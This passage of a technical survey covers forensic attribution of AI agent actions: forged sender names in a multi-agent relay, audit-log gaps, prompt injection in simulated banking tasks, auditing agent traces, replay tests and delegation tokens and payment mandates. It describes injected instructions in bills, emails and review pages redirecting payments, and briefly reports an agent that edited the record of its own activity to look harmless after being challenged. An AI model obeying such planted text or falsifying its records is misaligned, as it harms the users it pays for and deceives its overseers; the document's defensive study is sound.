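The repair slowed the relay only a little. Sending a short message through the original relay took a median of 0.29 milliseconds longer than sending it directly, and the repair raised this to 0.53. With 16 simultaneous senders, the repaired relay handled 8% fewer messages per second. Alzahrani and Alaskar report that figure in their summary, but the loss was about 15% with four senders and 17% with one. Some of this may be noise, because the direct route, which the repair did not change, also varied by up to 4% between the two runs. The slowdown would matter little in a research project, where the half-second wait between mailbox checks already delayed a typical message by 265 milliseconds.

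Asserted identity is a problem not only in Connexin, a small research system, but also in Agent2Agent, an open protocol Google introduced in 2025 to let agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed its specification in *A2ABreak* and found eleven weaknesses that remain even when every party follows the rules and turns on all the optional safeguards. An agent advertises its skills on a card it writes itself, and nobody has to verify them. Unlike Connexin's original relay, agents authenticate whoever contacts them directly, but the protocol doesn't carry the first requester's identity down a chain of agents. Lotfi and colleagues studied only the written rules, so their results don't show how often attackers exploit these weaknesses.

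Connexin's fix would be hard to copy across organisations because it depends on a single relay to issue every token. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a log entry can be attributed only if it can be reliably tied to the agent that produced it. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but agents that people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer.

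### A scripted attacker on one computer

The experiment used no language model. The attacker was a script, the messages were synthetic, and the two agents ran on a single host. The results therefore show what a compromised agent could do but not how often a real model would do it. Giving the attacker control of the worker's code is also a strong assumption. An attacker who uses a hidden sentence to take over a model controls only the model's output, and in many systems ordinary software fills in the sender's name. In those systems, the model couldn't forge the name unless it could run commands, as the OpenClaw agents could.

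Alzahrani and Alaskar assumed the relay was sound and did not test whether an agent could break out of its container. Their tokens would not stop an attacker who could read the relay's traffic or memory. They wrote both the repair and the tests, with help from Anthropic's Claude, so an attack they overlooked in the repair could also be missing from the tests.

These limits hardly weaken the main finding, because it follows from the system's design. If a relay doesn't require a credential, the name on a message can't establish whether the worker or the reviewer sent it. It is unknown how many systems in clinical use have the same fault.

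### False, missing and altered records

Some records in Connexin's original ledger were false, such as those that named the reviewer as the sender of the worker's messages. The ledger also lacked some records, such as those of the mailbox reads. An investigator may also find records that somebody altered after the system wrote them. Each kind of fault leads to different mistakes and takes different evidence to expose.

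| Record | How it arises | Likely mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The system writes something untrue | Blaming whoever the entry names | A source that checked the identity independently |
| Missing | The system writes no entry, or leaves out a detail | Assuming that nothing happened | Another system's record of the same event |
| Altered | Somebody changes or deletes an entry later | Relying on the later version | An earlier copy, or a tamper-evident log |

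A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes visible, would not have exposed Connexin's forgeries, because nobody changed those entries after the relay wrote them.

Forensic researchers have long made similar distinctions. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers on anti-forensics, the deliberate obstruction of digital investigations. It cites Harris's 2006 classification, which separates destroying evidence, hiding it, eliminating its sources and counterfeiting it. Counterfeiting produces false records, eliminating sources produces missing ones, and destruction is an extreme form of alteration. Records can also go missing when nobody means to hide anything, which anti-forensics doesn't cover.

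On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause this gap, which Korman describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published that August. Korman found the gap by accident while testing one of Pistachio's own products, and concluded that ordinary users could have caused it by accident too.

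Reports differ on what the log contained. Korman calls it "empty", while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. The headline of heise online's *AI assistant* says Copilot "falsified" access logs, although the article describes "an empty log entry". If the event was logged without the file's name, the log correctly showed that an employee had used Copilot but omitted the detail an investigator would most want. A company that suspected a departing employee of taking its customer list would have seen a record of a conversation with Copilot but no mention of the list.

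Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. It did not give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier for security flaws, and said it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury, of the security firm Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix with the same kind of request and found that the log now listed the files.

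The fix presumably left older entries incomplete. Microsoft also keeps records of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes, so an investigator might still identify a file from the text of its summary. But customers who didn't know about the gap had no reason to look there, and would have taken a log without the file's name as evidence that nobody had opened it. This makes Microsoft's decision not to tell them hard to defend.

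Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also failed to log some administrative actions in August and September 2025, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four event types Datadog had reported were again being logged inconsistently.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent in one of the institute's tests that edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody challenged it.

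### Is a false log worse than none?

Alzahrani and Alaskar write that an inaccurate log that people trust is "arguably worse than a missing one" because it leads to confident mistakes. They add that record-keeping duties such as the EU AI Act's are based on the assumption that the entries are true.

The British Post Office scandal supports them. The Post Office held the people who ran its branches liable for losses that appeared in Horizon, its accounting software. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, it insisted that the data were "wholly reliable", but the losses were illusory and many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) opened that rule to review. Having no record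 would have been better in those cases, since the losses existed only in the accounts.

Connexin's forged messages, however, were actually sent, so throwing away the ledger would have lost the true parts of each entry, such as the time and the recipient, along with the false name.

Suppose that acting on a correct name in the log does one unit of good, acting on a wrong name does *h* units of harm, and no one acts without a name. The log is then better than nothing only if the share of correct names is above *h*/(1 + *h*). That threshold is 50% if a wrong accusation does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much.

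In the impersonation attacks, none of the 100 names that Connexin's original ledger recorded was correct. The ledger might still pass either test on ordinary traffic, when agents have no reason to lie about their names. But investigators consult a ledger after something has gone wrong, and an attacker is most likely to have forged the entries they need.

A missing record does less harm when the reader knows it is missing. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a method for dividing responsibility among agents, with the result given as a range instead of a single figure. If somebody deletes evidence, the range widens, so the result becomes less certain instead of pointing at the wrong agent. Copilot's customers didn't have that protection, because they didn't know their logs had gaps. Like an unnoticed gap, a false name can clear a guilty person, but it can also accuse an innocent one.

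Alzahrani and Alaskar's claim therefore seems right about the sender's name, since a blank would have been safer than "reviewer". The claim is too strong if it covers the whole ledger, because an investigator could still have used the ledger to find out when each forged message arrived and where it went.

### The right agent, the wrong instruction

The repaired ledger gives good evidence of which agent sent a message but, like Ortiz's log, does not show whose instruction the agent was following. If the worker obeyed a hidden sentence in a medical article that said to leave patients over 80 out of the study, it would send the shortened list under its own name and by a permitted route, and the repaired relay would accept it. Alzahrani and Alaskar did not try to control what agents put in the messages they are allowed to send.

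A hospital agent in another experiment passed even stricter identity checks while misstating what a patient had authorised. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a simulation of insurance claims in which a patient's agent sent a request to a hospital's agent, which passed it to an insurer's. Each agent signed its requests with its own key. The patient's authorisation travelled with the request, protected by a code that anyone with a shared key could compute. The system rejected 14 of 15 tampering attempts, and the exception tested one component in isolation.

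The researchers then gave the hospital's agent the shared key, as the design allowed. It raised the authorised limit from €120 to €9,000, computed a new code and signed the request with its own key. The request passed every check. A log at the insurer would correctly show the hospital's agent as the sender, but the €9,000 limit would appear to come from the patient. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's own signature on the authorisation throughout the chain, which would expose the change.

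That signature would still not show why the hospital's agent had raised the limit. The agent might have been following the hospital's orders or a sentence in a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one of the emails requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had asked only for a summary, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can verify which agent called it, but it cannot tell that the order came from an email.

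## Reconstructing which document sent an agent's bank transfer astray

After a hijacked agent has paid out money, an investigator may be able to trace the instruction to a particular email or document, provided somebody saved what the agent read and the saved records can still be linked. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested whether two language models could trace the details of simulated bank transactions through saved logs. The models often named the right document when nothing in their evidence could show it was right.

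### A simulated bank and 694 runs

The transactions took place in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for studying prompt injection that simulates email, chat, travel and banking services. Each service has a set of user tasks and a set of attacker's goals, and each test pairs one task with one goal. The Banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and nine attacker's goals, which gives 144 combinations. One of the user tasks is to pay a bill saved as a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then inspects the accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

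AgentDojo measures whether an attack worked. Yun and colleagues wanted to study what an investigator could find out afterwards, so they asked each agent to write a short account before every tool call, with a list of the inputs it was relying on. They call this list the Basis, and it refers to inputs by short labels such as "in-3". The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacker could add text to one document or transaction description, but could not change the user's messages, the tools or the logs.

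Of 696 planned runs, 694 finished. Fixed rules about what the user had authorised classified 23 of these as incidents, 394 as non-incidents and 277 (40%) as unresolved, even though the logs from the simulated bank were complete. At least five of the 23 incidents occurred when no attack text had reached the agent, so an unauthorised action on its own is fairly weak evidence of an attacker.

For the reconstruction test, the researchers took all 48 runs without an attack and used a fixed formula to pick 48 with a basic attack. They used another rule to select one action from each run and one value in that action, with preference given to recipients and account numbers. There was a usable action in 64 of the 96 runs. The researchers ignored whether the attack had succeeded, so most of the 64 cases are probably ordinary transactions. These suit the test because its purpose is to trace where a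 value came from, not to determine whether anyone had bad intentions.

### What "in-3" refers to

In the paper's worked example, an agent reads a bill and pays it. The log stores the bill's text as the result of the first action, at the address act-01.result. The second action sends money to the account number in the bill, and the agent gives "in-3" as its Basis. An investigator would want to know whether the account number appeared in the user's own request, which outside records contained it before the transfer, and which of those records the agent cited.

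The last two questions have exact definitions. Let *s* be the value under investigation, here the account number, and *a* the action, here the transfer. Each outside record *e* has an address in the log, ℓ(*e*). The records that contain the value are

H(*s*, *a*) = { ℓ(*e*) : *e* was available before *a*, and *s* occurs in *e* }.

In the example, H contains only the address of the bill. The bank's confirmation of the transfer repeats the account number but comes too late to count. Now let B(*a*) be the labels in the agent's Basis for the action, and let *m* be the table that gives the address for each label. The records that contain the value and that the agent also cited are

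J(*s*, *a*) = H(*s*, *a*) ∩ { *m*(*b*) : *b* is in B(*a*) },

where ∩ keeps only the addresses that the two sets share. The table has a row linking in-3 to act-01.result, so J is also the bill.

An investigator can work out H from the tool log alone, but needs the table as well to work out J. The table provides evidence binding, a preserved link between an identifier used in a log and the exact record it refers to. Without it, "in-3" could refer to the bill, the user's request or anything else the agent had read. The bill is the obvious guess because it is the only earlier record containing the right number, and in this example that guess is correct.

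Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two reader models, named the bill both with the table and without it. A test that checked only for the right answer would give it full marks twice. Yun and colleagues therefore scored several things separately:

- **Agreement with the full record** means that the answer matches the complete log, including parts the reader never saw.
- **Grounded correctness** means that the answer is exactly what the supplied evidence justifies. If the evidence is missing, the reader earns this point by declining to answer.
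- **An unsupported assertion** is a definite claim that goes beyond the supplied evidence, even if it happens to be true.

Without the table, Sonnet's answer agreed with the full record but was an unsupported assertion. With the table, the same answer was grounded.

### Twenty-two lucky answers

The table mattered in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, the agent gave no Basis or cited no record that could have contained the value. The second reader was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

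| Reader and evidence (28 cases) | Correctly declined | Supported finding | Unsupported assertion | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, then assumed that the agent had cited such a record. That assumption was right in 24 of the 28 cases. In the other four, the agent had cited something else, and nobody could have identified those four without the table.

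Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised Sonnet's grounded answers from 26 to 49, but its agreement with the full record rose only from 46 to 49. A developer who measured only agreement might reasonably conclude that the table was hardly worth storing.

A second opinion would not have exposed the guesses. In 11 cases without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer. An investigator might take their agreement as confirmation, much as Doug and Mira were reassured by agreeing about a message neither could verify. Replacing labels like "in-3" with random ones did not reliably help either. Luna's unsupported assertions fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26.

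Citations without a table may be worse than no citations. In an earlier round, the readers saw only the tool log, and in all 64 cases both correctly declined to say what the agent had cited. When the researchers added the agent's account, with its labels but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. The account also did not help them find records containing the value. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

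Yun and colleagues also wrote an ordinary program that searches for the exact value and looks up labels in the table. Given the same evidence as the models, it answered or declined correctly in all 64 cases, with and without the table. Even with a complete table, the models got 12 to 16 of the 64 wrong, often by naming an extra record or declining when they could have answered. An investigator with this kind of question should use the program, which also can't obey an instruction hidden in the bill, as a model might. But the program matches text exactly, so it would miss an account number that the agent had rewritten with spaces.

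The researchers removed the tables deliberately, so the results don't show how often real systems lose them. The cases come from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. But regardless of the sample, if nothing in the evidence connects "in-3" to the bill, no reader can establish the connection, no matter how often the guess turns out to be right.

### The source of a number and the cause of a payment

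The program would give the same answers for an honest payment and a theft. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay December's bill. In the honest case, the agent pays the account number in the bill. In the theft, an attacker has added a sentence to the bill with a different account number, and the agent pays that one. In both cases the number is missing from the customer's request, H is the bill, and J is the bill if the agent cited it.

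The difference lies in the text around the number and in what the customer had asked for. *AttriGuard* (2026), a proposed defence against prompt injection, makes a useful distinction between "intent-supported" actions, which the user's task justifies, and "observation-driven" ones, which depend on untrusted material more than the task warrants. A customer who asks an agent to pay a bill expects it to take the supplier's account number from the bill, but not to obey a sentence there that orders an extra transfer. Changed payment details are harder to classify, since a real supplier can also move to a new bank, and searching the log cannot establish how much the customer meant to leave to the document.

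The agent's citations are weak evidence of what caused a transfer. In a separate set of 54 attacked runs, Yun and colleagues found four incidents, all involving GPT-5.4 mini on the same bill task. In all four, the agent's Basis for its first unauthorised action omitted the input that contained the attack, although two of the agents had cited that input earlier in the run. An investigator who checked only the citations for the payment would have ruled out the document that carried the attack. A Basis is text the model generated, like Ash's accounts of its own conduct, so even a perfectly preserved table shows only what the agent claimed to rely on.

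### Running the transfer again

A more direct way to test for a cause is to remove the suspect text and run the agent again. Yun and colleagues tried this with the one case that qualified, running it twice with the text and twice without. No incident occurred in any of the four runs, so the test could not show whether the text had mattered.

Two runs were far too few. If an incident recurs in 20% of replays, it will appear in neither of two replays 64% of the time. A 90% chance of seeing it at least once would require 11 replays, and comparing the rates with and without the text would require more. The true recurrence rate may be lower than 20%, since only about 3% of the runs in the main study were incidents.

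The investigator learns more by deleting only the suspect sentence, or by replacing it with harmless text of the same length in case the length matters, than by deleting the whole bill. Deleting the bill would stop an honest payment as well as a theft, so it would prove only that the agent needed the bill.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call for a test of this kind to support any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history. The investigator would restore the system to its state before the action, change only what the agent sees, and let it continue. One of the changes they describe fits wrong-principal cases well because it keeps the words the same but makes them appear to come from somebody else. In an experiment they cite, moving an identical wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and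 a user, tool or memory raised the rate at which models corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points. A similar test could show whether an agent would have obeyed the sentence in the bill regardless of who seemed to have written it.

A saved copy of the earlier state can omit information needed to replay the run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and ran a fixed script from each saved copy. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They lacked the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched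 the original.

The script reached the same final result in every case, and the test involved no language model, so it is unclear how much such differences would change an agent's behaviour. They could matter in a bank, where a failed payment might make an agent look for another way to pay. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on its provider's servers. If so, the investigator has to repeat both versions many times and compare how often the transfer occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this approach to individual steps, regenerating one and measuring how much the pattern of outcomes shifts. Its developer has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that it gives no figure for how closely its replays match the original.

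### Finding the cause by reading

Since replays use a lot of resources, many researchers have tried to find causes from the transcript alone. Their starting point was *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking, for each run, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their first labels. The best automated methods named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than chance.

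Scores have since improved a lot. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the transcript to a language model and trains a smaller network on the model's internal activity to recognise the decisive step. This method found the exact step in 45% of Who&When runs from automatically generated systems and 33% of those from a hand-built one. It reached 91% on Who&When Pro, a newer collection with less natural failures because researchers inserted the errors themselves, after training on other runs from the same collection.

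These methods look for the step that made a task fail, but a hijacked agent may still complete its task. It can pay the customer's bill correctly and then make a second transfer to the attacker. Patterns in transcripts can also reflect how the examples were chosen rather than what caused the attacks to succeed. In a collection of attacks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived in responses from online services, but 84.6% of the test tasks used that route, so the first figure is not evidence that those responses are especially dangerous.

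#### Asking a narrower question

One action can have several origins. A hidden sentence might trigger a bank transfer that follows a company rule and uses an account number from a bill. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the auditor ask about one aspect of an action at a time. Its benchmark has 1,396 questions about recorded actions, each labeled with the correct source. Some of the recordings come from AgentDojo and the rest from simulated customer service.

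The method uses three small open models, none of which has to be the model that ran the agent. For each model, the method compares the recorded action with an alternative that leaves out the detail in question, such as a transfer without that account number. It measures how strongly each earlier passage affects the model's preference between the two, and gives extra weight to passages related to the question. If all three models rank the same passage first, the system picks it. If they disagree, another model chooses from their top candidates.

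| Question about the action | Correct source, Liu and colleagues | Correct source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The system leads overall but does poorly on the question that matters most for a misdirected transfer, which is where the account number came from. In 73% of its errors on this question, it chose a later mention of the value instead of the record that introduced it. A plain text search for the earliest record containing the value would avoid this mistake whenever the value appears word for word.

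Both systems did very well at tracing unsafe actions, which in this benchmark come from AgentDojo, and this is promising for wrong-principal cases. However, the auditor had already picked out an unsafe action to ask about. In a real log full of permitted payments, finding that action may be harder than tracing it. Liu and colleagues also say that their results describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish what caused the action inside the model, or who was responsible. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions because another source was plausible, so even the correct answers were sometimes debatable.

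#### Choosing which actions to read

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, address how to find the suspicious action in the first place. Simple rules flag risky actions and sequences, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. Before a flagged action takes effect, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the agent's recent history and judges whether the action is harmful. In an illustrative phishing attack, the auditor traced a change in the trusted-sender list back to instructions in an email.

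The test used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. The system detected 72.8% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the safe ones. Auditing every action instead detected 81.5% but wrongly flagged 11.8%, and it used more than three times as much text. The system also caught all ten attacks in each of two simulated scenarios, with no false alarms.

The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted it as a detection whenever Sonnet's provider refused to process a request that contained harmful material, which happened sometimes. Of the system's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal alone. Without those, the rate is at least 55.6%. Counting a refusal as an alarm makes sense if the aim is to block an action, but a refusal is of little use to an investigator because it comes with no explanation and no list of the records behind it.

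A verdict of "malicious" also doesn't show which principal the agent wrongly obeyed. The test runs included harmful requests from users and careless work on harmless tasks, and either can receive the same verdict as an injection. Zhang, Yang and Xu assume that nobody has tampered with the logs. At these error rates, and with the illustrative rate of one hijacked session in 1,000, a flagged session would have about a 1.2% chance of being hijacked, which is good enough for deciding what to read next.

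### What to save, and in what order

An ordinary log may narrow the search without identifying the document. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a research assistant that had given a false answer about Nvidia's share price. The log covered the plan, the web pages and the calls to the model. This let the analyst narrow the source to the user's collection of documents, but the log did not record which file the assistant had opened. The analyst had to consider 1,518 places in the program's code where the bad text could have entered.

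The tool Origin maps the code so that the analyst can ask only about the parts that read stored documents, or only about those that read the web. In eight simulated or reconstructed attacks on five applications, it led to the right place in the code each time. If the program had logged the data that passed through it, the analyst can name the poisoned file. Otherwise the analyst can only tell the developers where to add logging for next time. Origin doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, where the model decides at each step what to do next.

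It is easier to save the right evidence from the start. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts a rule from traditional forensics that investigators should collect first whatever will disappear first. Its order begins with the working memory of the chips that run the model, which is rarely recoverable. The table roughly follows the rest of this order and applies it to the transfer.

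| Collect | Evidence | How an investigator can lose it | What it can show about the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The full prompt as the model received it, including the user's request and any retrieved text | It usually disappears after the request unless software logs it | Whether the account number came from the user or a document |
| With the prompt | The table of identifiers | Its labels apply only to that run | Which record the agent cited |
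| Next | Tool calls and their results | Nobody was recording them | What the agent sent to the bank, and what it had read |
| Next | Server logs, with the model's version and settings | Logging was off, or the provider has since changed the model | Which model to use in a replay |
| Next | The stored documents | Somebody edits or replaces them | The bill's file name and full text |
| Next | The agent's memory and saved history | Later sessions add to it or overwrite it | Whether an instruction arrived in an earlier session |
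| Last | The model's weights and training data | They are stable, but the developer may not share them | Whether training could explain the behaviour |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun don't mention identifier tables. These belong beside the prompt because a label such as "in-3" may refer to a different record in the next run, and a copy of the bill can't show which record it referred to originally. The agent's memory deserves more attention than its low position suggests, since an attacker can plant an instruction in one session that takes effect in another. An investigator who saved only the session with the transfer might see the agent recall the instruction but not where it came from.

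The model's version is easy to record during the run but may be impossible to establish later. A provider can update a model without telling its customers, and a replay on the new version may be poor evidence of how the old one behaved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. There is no standard method for doing this yet.

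### Findings from partial access

Most investigators will have only some of this evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by how much access the investigator has. White-box access, typically the developer's, includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access, which a company using somebody else's model might have, includes prompts, logs, documents and tool records. With black-box access, an outside regulator sees little more than inputs, outputs and their timing.

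In one illustrative case, a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The developer links the steering to poisoned training examples and reports high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and it reports medium confidence. The regulator has low confidence because it can show a pattern of harm but not whether it came from the model or from something the model had read, and by then the provider has changed the model.

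That ranking suits poisoned training data better than a hidden sentence in a bill. For the transfer, the most useful evidence is the prompt, the bill and the tool calls, all of which are grey-box evidence. The developer's access to the weights would add little, and without the firm's records the developer might not know there was a bill. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the party first affected by an incident often can't get the evidence that best explains it. When the cause is an instruction injected into a document, that party can often keep the best evidence itself if it turned on logging beforehand. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their process as an initial framework and have not tested it on a body of real investigations.

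It is therefore safer to fit each statement to the record behind it than to give the whole investigation one level of confidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent sent this sum to this account | The tool call and the bank's reply |
| The bill contained the account number before the transfer | The bill as the agent received it, and the order of events |
| The agent cited the bill | The agent's Basis and the table of identifiers |
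| The customer did not supply the account number | The customer's complete request, including earlier messages and standing instructions |
| The bill contained an instruction to the agent | The full text of the bill |
| The instruction caused the transfer | Repeated runs with and without it, on the same version of the model |
| A particular person added the instruction | Records from whoever wrote, sent or stored the bill |

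A firm with good logs could support the first five statements without any knowledge of the model's internals. A regulator with only the outputs might struggle to support the second. If a record is missing, the report should name it and leave that statement open, even when the answer seems obvious. "The agent cited in-3, and we have no table for that run" is a proper finding, and it can be revised if the table turns up.

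Any claim that the sentence caused the transfer should include the run counts. If the transfer recurred in 9 of 20 runs with the sentence in the bill and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the sentence made the transfer more likely, as long as the restored system closely matched the original. If the transfer recurred in neither set, as in Yun and colleagues' four runs, the investigator could still report that the bill contained the instruction and that the agent read it before paying, but not that the instruction led to the payment.

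## Signed permissions and provenance records

Investigators of a misdirected payment usually have to rely on whatever logs exist. Several groups want software to record what authorized each action, and where the material behind it came from, as the agent works. This section compares their proposals using a single purchase as an example.

Suppose Ortiz, the wholesaler, signs a statement permitting an agent to buy a pair of shoes for up to $200 from any shop. While comparing prices, the agent opens a review page in which somebody has hidden an instruction to buy from one particular shop. The agent obeys, and the shop, which is fraudulent, charges $180 and sends nothing. Whoever hid the instruction is a wrong principal, but the purchase was still within the permission Ortiz signed, because it was for shoes, cost less than $200, and could be made at any shop.

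### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a family of standards that lets software use somebody's account without knowing their password. The software presents a token, which typically states whose account it may use and for what. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how software can swap one token for another that suits the next service. The new token can be an impersonation token, which names only the user, so the service can't tell that an agent is involved. It can also be a delegation token, which names the agent as well, in a field called "act", for actor.

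The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) specifies the token's fields. If Ortiz's agent presented such a token to the digital wallet that holds Ortiz's card, the token would look roughly like this.

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The principal who gave the authority | Ortiz |
| act.sub | The party using the authority | Ortiz's shopping agent |
| client_id | The registered application | The shopping app |

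The token proves that the issuing server accepted this agent as acting for Ortiz. That can help an investigation. In the ServiceNow ticket attack, if the audit entry had named the agent as well as the administrator, an investigator would have known to look at what the agent had been reading.

But Ortiz's token does not name the author of the review page, who never requested a token. The token is the same whether the agent pays an honest shop or the fraudulent one.

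Most current standards work concerns longer chains, in which one agent passes a task to another. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors but gives no common rules for preserving or checking the list, and proposes six ways to do so. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the same fields to the short-lived tokens that services pass among themselves. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing protocols to agents and defines no new one. This last draft has advanced furthest at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where a working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft by September 2026. Raut's draft was still an individual proposal in May.

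The US standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should last longer than a single task. It also asks for comments on auditing, non-repudiation (keeping a party from later denying what it did) and controls against prompt injection. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and plans a demonstration project.

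Signed permissions and provenance records should help in cases like the hospital agent's, where a patient's limit was raised and the question was which agent in a chain had changed the authorisation. They do little for Ortiz, because even a perfect record would show only genuine links from Ortiz to the shopping agent to the wallet.

### Mandates for a pair of shoes

A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has permitted an agent to do. It is more specific than a token, which might allow the agent to make purchases in general. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is built around mandates. *Agents of Commerce*, an early account, describes three kinds of mandate, one each for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds, each of which can be open or closed.

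| | Open: before the agent has found anything | Closed: for one finished order |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Which items and shops the user will accept | The order, as the shop signed it |
| Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, the payee and the card | This sum, to this shop, for that order |

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary code must therefore do all the checking. The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

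Ortiz's purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. Ortiz approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them.
2. Ortiz leaves. The agent reads the review page and goes to the fraudulent shop, which signs an order for one pair of shoes at $180.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key.
4. Ortiz's wallet checks the Payment Mandates and releases a payment token.
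5. The shop checks the Checkout Mandates, its payment processor checks the token, and both issue signed receipts.

| Check | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The signature on the open mandates is valid | Wallet, payment processor and shop | Pass |
| The agent's key is the one the open mandates name | Wallet, payment processor and shop | Pass |
| $180 is within the $200 limit | Wallet | Pass |
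| The payee is on the list of allowed shops | Nobody, because Ortiz allowed any shop | No check |
| The payment belongs to this order | Payment processor | Pass |
| The order meets the user's terms for items | The fraudulent shop | Pass |

AP2 leaves the last check, verifying the Checkout Mandate, to the merchant, who in this case is the thief. That arrangement makes sense when the merchant is honest and the agent is the suspect. The wallet and the banks verify the Payment Mandate, which identifies the order only by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the order's text. They know that Ortiz's agent is paying this shop $180, but not what it is buying. Even someone who saw the whole order would find nothing wrong with it, because the shop can write "shoes" on an order it never means to fill.

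Ortiz may not have been able to sign for "shoes" in any useful sense. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a constraint that lists acceptable items by identifier, often a product number, but none for a category of goods. A mandate that covers any shop could not practically list every shop's product numbers. Developers may define new constraints, but a verifier that doesn't recognise one has to treat it as failed. The machine-readable part of Ortiz's mandate might therefore contain little more than a spending limit, the agent's key and an expiry time.

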